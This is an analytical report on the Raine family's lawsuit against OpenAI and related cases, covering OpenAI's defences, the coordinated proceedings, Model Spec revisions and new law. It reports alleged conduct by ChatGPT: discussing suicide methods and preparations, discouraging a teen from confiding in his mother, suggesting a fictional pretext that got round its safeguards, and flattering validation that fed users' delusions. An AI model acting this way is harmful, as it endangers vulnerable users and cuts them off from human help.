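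OpenAI gives most prominence to its claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The Raines accept that some replies included such referrals but call them "perfunctory". They say that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange, and that when it did suggest help, it continued the conversation. Both accounts can be true. The family counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, so there may have been about a dozen mentions for each referral, although the two sides may be counting different units. The timing of the referrals matters more than their total, because a hundred of them would not make up for ChatGPT's advice on March 27 against confiding in his mother, or its discussion of his preparations on the last night.

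OpenAI also argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. The family can hardly dispute this, because their complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history weakens their description of him as "filled with optimism" in the fall of 2024. They respond that vulnerable minors were foreseeable users and that OpenAI owed them reasonable care. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but it does not excuse a product that gives dangerous information to someone who has disclosed that history.

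According to OpenAI's answer, Adam also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. In one example from the family's chat excerpts, he wrote on March 24 that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had said nothing. The family faults ChatGPT for treating her silence as confirmation of his worst fears and presenting itself as the one who did see him. While OpenAI's argument concerns whether others could have stepped in, the family argues that ChatGPT made it less likely that they would.

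The company also argued that Adam got detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from at least one other AI service and a website devoted to the subject. The amended complaint does not address other sources. It alleges that ChatGPT explained to him the method he used and reviewed his preparations hours before he died. If OpenAI is right, the family will struggle to argue that he could not have learned the method without ChatGPT. But the other sources do not explain ChatGPT's comments on his preparations or its advice about his family.

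OpenAI said that Adam got around the safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was creating a character. This may explain some of ChatGPT's replies, but it does not explain two that the family describes. In March, according to Raine and Raine, ChatGPT answered a direct question about methods before Adam had offered any pretext. It then said, unprompted, that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and that it was also there if his reasons were personal. He claimed to be building a character only after that, when ChatGPT resisted a more specific question. On the last night, by the family's account, he used no pretext and ChatGPT acknowledged what he meant.

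Finally, OpenAI argued that Adam broke its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family responds that he used the product in a reasonably foreseeable way and that his death was not "the result of misuse or chance". In California, misuse completely defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, although a user's own fault can reduce the damages. OpenAI will find it hard to call this use unforeseeable, because it had written instructions, with sample replies, for responding to users who ask about suicide methods or say that they might kill themselves.

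### The request for memorial records

Before filing its answer, OpenAI asked the family for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of everyone who attended. It made the requests in discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other, and also asked who had supervised Adam over the previous five years. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the requests "despicable" for targeting grieving parents. According to Ostrovsky, the Financial Times reported the request for the attendee list on the day the family amended its complaint. Ostrovsky adds that critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring had earlier accused the company of serving them with overly broad demands, which some described as intimidation.

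The requests are clearly connected to OpenAI's answer. Teachers, relatives and friends might know how Adam was before he used ChatGPT and whether he asked them for help, and the request about supervisors is a fairly direct way to find such people. Attendance at a memorial is a much poorer guide, since it includes people who barely knew him, and footage of mourners is unlikely to show what caused his death. OpenAI could have asked for the names of people close to him without requesting attendance records or footage.

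### Coordination and the state of the case

In November 2025 the plaintiffs in seven other suits over ChatGPT asked for one judge to hear their cases and the Raines'. California allows such coordination when cases in different courts share important questions. Each suit remains separate, with its own facts and damages. These plaintiffs argued that the cases involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT. A single judge would avoid duplicated work and conflicting rulings in a field with few appeal decisions.

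OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it after a hearing on January 30, 2026. His written order of February 3, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers the Raine suit and 11 others. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, perhaps because it included one that Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

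Murphy did not set out the Raines' reasons for objecting, but his order immediately delayed their case. He suspended all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned and barred discovery motions and further challenges to the pleadings in the meantime. The family therefore could not ask the court to make OpenAI hand over records about the rule changes, and OpenAI could not ask it to enforce the request for memorial records. The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over disputed answers to discovery requests. OpenAI had already filed its own motion to suspend proceedings, which Murphy took off the calendar because his order made it unnecessary.

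A central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims would probably fail, and the negligent design claim could be at risk too. A California trial judge dismissed a claim of that kind against Meta in 2023, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service than a product. The judge in the Character.AI case treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Neither ruling binds the San Francisco court.

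The October amendment may help the Raines on this point because it focuses on choices OpenAI made about how the model should behave. That could also matter if OpenAI invokes Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from lawsuits over content that other people post. ChatGPT composes its own replies, and the family blames OpenAI's design for them.

The coordinated group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The article described the product-or-service dispute as a central legal question. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), published the same day, reported that the families did not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

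## Changes to ChatGPT, later lawsuits and new law, September 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI revised the Model Spec four times between September 2025 and August 2026 and gave teenagers a version of ChatGPT with stricter defaults. But it kept the instruction that the Raines' argument most clearly calls for changing, which says that ChatGPT should never quit a conversation about mental health. The instruction remained in the revision of October 27, 2025, five days after the family amended its complaint.

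### What OpenAI changed

The first revision came on September 12, 2025, 17 days after the family sued. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* present it mainly as an update for AI agents. OpenAI renamed the Platform level "Root" and put it above a separate System level, where rules can vary with factors such as a user's age. It also added a section called "No other objectives". According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), that section commits the company to optimizing replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The section directly addresses the family's charge about engagement, but OpenAI wrote it after Adam's death, so it is poor evidence of what the company wanted in May 2024 or February 2025.

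In the October 27 text, OpenAI repeated that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm", which was now a Root level rule. OpenAI left the mental health entry as a User level default and kept its statement that ChatGPT "should never change or quit the conversation". It also kept its example of a wrong reply, in which ChatGPT says it is not a therapist and gives a crisis line.

The additions concern signs of danger and isolation. ChatGPT should now respond to indirect hints of suicidal intent as it would to an open statement. A new section at Root level, "Respect real-world ties", bars any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". One of its examples of a bad reply encourages a user who is tired of friends to rely on ChatGPT instead. The family says ChatGPT did something similar on March 27, when it advised Adam against opening up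 to his mother.

On December 18, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document's first separate section for minors. The first commitment in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) is to put teen safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals". ChatGPT should refuse to take part in self-harm or "any efforts to conceal harm", and should encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. If the risk is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. The rule on concealment would cover the advice ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam on hiding an injury. OpenAI's summary of the principles includes no instruction for ChatGPT to end a conversation.

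By then OpenAI had also rolled out parental controls and was starting to estimate users' ages, treating those it was unsure about as minors. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, five months after Matthew Raine told the Senate that OpenAI should withdraw the model if it could not guarantee ChatGPT's safety. In the release note, OpenAI grouped GPT-4o with other "legacy models" and gave no safety reason. In March, it reduced a newer model's use of "teaser-style phrasing", such as closing lines that begin "If you want…". The Raines had complained that ChatGPT closed with offers to keep talking, but OpenAI described the change as one of tone.

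OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the teen version on August 18. OpenAI places users in it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. According to the headline of Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teen version "doesn't talk about sex or suicide". OpenAI makes the weaker claim that the safeguards are "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content. Taken literally, the headline describes something like the rule that the Raines say OpenAI once had for everyone, but OpenAI's wording does not rule out a supportive conversation about suicide.

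OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on the same day, mainly to clarify how ChatGPT should relate to teenagers. It mentioned no change to the instruction against quitting a conversation in its summaries of the December and August revisions.

The table compares these steps with the court orders that the Raines requested in August 2025.

| The family's request | What OpenAI had announced by August 2026 |
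|---|---|
| Age verification for all users | Age estimates, with a way for adults to prove their age |
| Parental controls | Controls for parents who link their account to a teenager's |
| Reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Notifications in "limited high-risk situations" |
| Refusals about methods that no user can get around | A Root level ban on enabling self-harm, and training to consider context |
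| Automatic ending of conversations about methods | No equivalent; break reminders during long sessions |
| Clear warnings about dependency | Break reminders, and cues that ChatGPT is an AI |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | OpenAI's own test results for users under 18 |

The overlap does not prove that the lawsuit caused the changes. The October amendment is especially unlikely to have caused the October revision, because OpenAI had already updated its default model on October 3 to handle distress better and had worked with clinicians for months. The August complaint could have had more influence, since most of the changes came after it. In its October and December posts, OpenAI credits outside experts and does not mention the case. In *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, Curry (2025) links the pressure on the company to chatbots' growing role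 in teenagers' lives.

### Whether ending a conversation protects a suicidal user

Both sides accept that ChatGPT should refuse to give instructions for suicide. They disagree over whether it should then stay in the conversation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on the day of the October revision, gives the fullest figures. Clinicians rated a sample of 630 replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations, the updated model complied with OpenAI's desired behavior 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI picked cases that were likely to go wrong, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use.

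OpenAI also tested long conversations, where it had admitted that safeguards can weaken. It based the scenarios on real situations, again chose ones likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It did not say whether this meant 95% of conversations or 95% of replies, and the difference is large. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being acceptable, a conversation with 20 replies would have only a 36% chance of having no bad replies.

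These results suggest that newer models are safer than GPT-4o, but they do not settle whether ChatGPT should stay in a conversation about self-harm. OpenAI measured whether replies met its own standard, and its published rules treat ending the conversation as a mistake. A model that gave a crisis line and then closed the chat could have scored badly even if this made users safer. OpenAI reported no comparison between the two approaches and no data on what happened to users afterwards.

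Clinicians do not all agree on what a good reply is. Those who rated replies as "desirable" or "undesirable" for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time, while two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. More than 170 clinicians supported OpenAI's work, some by writing model answers. The clinicians whom the Raines cite recommended something closer to a brief handover to human help.

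Two other lawsuits, both about delusions rather than suicide, show what can go wrong when a chatbot stays in a conversation. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., Amended Complaint*, a Canadian entrepreneur alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him in May 2025 that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He spent more than 300 hours on it in 21 days and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. The complaint cites an analysis by Steven Adler, who ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The classifiers flagged 83% of those messages for excessive validation and 86% for unwavering agreement.

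This is a single conversation, and the rate of flags varied between conversations, but it shows how harm could build up through agreement, without any one answer that a refusal rule would catch. Brooks began to stop believing in his discoveries when Google's chatbot, Gemini, gave him the contradiction he needed. It kept talking to him and put the chance that the discoveries were real at close to zero.

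The other case suggests that ending a conversation does little to protect a user while ChatGPT keeps its memories of him. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., Amended Complaint*, a Wisconsin man came back to ChatGPT after about two months away, during psychiatric treatment. ChatGPT drew on its saved memories of him, greeted him as "you glorious maniac" and took up his old delusion.

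Ending chats automatically would also cut off many people who are in no danger. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and it warns that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will raise false alarms. If a detector caught 99% of such messages and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, then in a million messages it would flag 495 of the 500 real cases and nearly 10,000 false ones. If ChatGPT closed the chat at every flag, it would be wrong about 95% of the time.

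A stricter trigger for ending conversations would reduce that drawback. The case for ending a conversation is strongest when the danger is clear and the model has started to fail, as the Raines say happened on Adam's last night. Even then, closing the chat would not bring anyone to help him. An alert to a parent might, and ChatGPT could keep talking to him, but OpenAI sends these alerts only to parents who have linked their accounts to their child's.

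OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to connect an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress, a situation its single-message examples don't cover. ChatGPT is then supposed to refuse, calm the conversation and guide the user toward support.

### Later lawsuits and a California law

Brooks and Irwin, like the Raines, argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. They base this on the software's abilities rather than on a change in its written rules. Their main example is again ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce a copyrighted book. They also quote a statement that the system "will stop", but the rest of that sentence is about withholding an answer, not closing a chat.

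Irwin's complaint describes the Model Spec as a set of rules "designed to prevent the very harms at issue". The Raines blame OpenAI for the rules it wrote, while Irwin's description implies that the rules were sound and the product fell short of them. That would be easier to prove because it does not require showing that a particular sentence shaped the model's training, but it would do less to show that OpenAI weakened a protection on purpose.

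Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and British Columbia sued in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

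The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They say that ChatGPT has encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and fed delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people engaged, much as the Raines do. But a deception claim depends on whether what a company said matched what its product did, so the states do not need to prove that OpenAI ever loosened its rules. Bernard and Hendrix's examples of what the states call a façade of safety include OpenAI's nonprofit status and its app's age rating, but not the Model Spec.

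OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and cited its parental controls, break reminders and protections for minors in its defence. It also called for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

Private plaintiffs filed five more suits in the same week. One is a proposed federal class action over children's data. The other four come from people who say OpenAI's products harmed them. Tech Justice Law, which had already helped bring a dozen cases against OpenAI, expects those four to join the coordinated San Francisco proceeding that includes the Raines' case.

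California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on October 13, 2025. Its author, State Senator Steve Padilla, had cited Adam's death in urging colleagues to pass it. The law requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It does not require a chatbot to end the conversation. The law took effect in January 2026, so it did not apply to ChatGPT's replies to Adam.

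### Published rules as evidence

The Raines could compare OpenAI's rules over time only because the company had published them. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI gives accountability as a reason for publishing them. It says a public text helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". The family used the document in much this way, but to support a claim for damages.

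The same account offers OpenAI some protection. It calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says the Spec is written mainly for people rather than for the model. OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead. If it worked that way in early 2025, ChatGPT could have started to follow the February wording at once or as late as a month after Adam's death. OpenAI also says the Spec's examples are not meant to simulate full conversations, which may be why none of the suicide examples covers a crisis lasting weeks.

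The description of how OpenAI makes changes may be the most useful part for the family. Anyone at the company can comment or propose wording, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. If OpenAI worked like this in 2024 and 2025, there should be records of why it moved self-harm off the disallowed list and who objected. But a decision shared among so many people would be harder to attribute to Altman or another senior manager, which the family must do to win punitive damages.

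Lawsuits of this kind give AI companies a reason to publish less, or to write rules too vague to quote. But secrecy would protect them only partly, because plaintiffs can demand internal rules in discovery. Publishing rules can also help a defendant. OpenAI can point to a ban on enabling self-harm that was public throughout the months when Adam was using ChatGPT. So far, the company has kept publishing its rules. It released all four revisions within a year of the family's first complaint, and in March 2026 it released a set of tests that check its models against the document.
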